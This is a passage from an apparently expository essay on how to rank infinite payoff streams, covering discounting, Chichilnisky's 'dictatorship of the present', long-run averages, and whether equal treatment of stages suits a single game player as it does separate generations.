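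This ranking adds up the differences between two streams and uses the result only if it doesn't depend on the order of addition. Suppose payoffs take only finitely many values. If y is lower than x at only finitely many stages, y ranks above x when it is higher at infinitely many stages, and otherwise the sign of the total difference determines the ranking. If each stream is higher than the other at infinitely many stages, they stay unranked. So C ranks above A, but B is still unranked against both.

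The remaining gaps can be large. A stream that pays 0 at every millionth stage and 100 at all others is unranked against 1, 1, 1, …. Goodman and Lederman's theorem shows that ranking these two streams requires giving up one of their conditions, and they find those conditions compelling. One could equally take the example as evidence against the conditions. Quasi-independence is also disputable because, as they acknowledge, it rules out some egalitarian views.

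### Giving up another requirement

Discounting gives up equal treatment of stages, but it produces a complete, explicit ranking that Koopmans's conditions support. Critics object that it gives the present too much weight. Graciela Chichilnisky calls a rule a "dictatorship of the present" if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is some stage after which no changes to the streams can reverse the ranking. Discounting always has this property when payoffs are bounded.

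People who rank streams by their average or worst payoff give up full sensitivity instead. Their rankings are complete and treat all stages equally, but a gain at some stages may not raise a stream's rank.

Bossert and colleagues would keep all three requirements and do without a score. They argue that continuity and numerical scores are technical conditions, not ethical ones, so a ranking that lacks them isn't seriously deficient. This is a good reason not to reject a ranking merely for lacking a score. But it doesn't help a player choose a move, because proving that a complete ranking exists doesn't show which of two unranked streams to prefer.

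### Generations and stages

Most of these results come from economists who rank streams of well-being across generations. They often defend equal treatment with Henry Sidgwick's argument that when someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness. Discounting gives some people's happiness less weight than others' because of when they were born.

In a game, all the stages in a payoff stream belong to the same player. A player who gives less weight to stage 50 than to stage 1 doesn't wrong anybody else, so equal treatment of stages needs a different defense. One possible defense is that a payoff is worth just as much to the player whenever it arrives. This is plausible if the payoff already measures everything the player gains at that stage, but false if payoffs are money that can earn interest or if the game may stop before stage 50. Consistency over time doesn't require equal treatment,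 because a player with a constant discount factor also sticks to earlier plans.

Permutation invariance is even harder to defend for a single player, because the stages of a game, unlike the members of an infinite population, have a definite order. A player has good reason to care how often bad stages occur. Using long-run averages, the player can rank a stream with 0 at every millionth stage and 100 at all other stages far above a stream with 1 at every stage.
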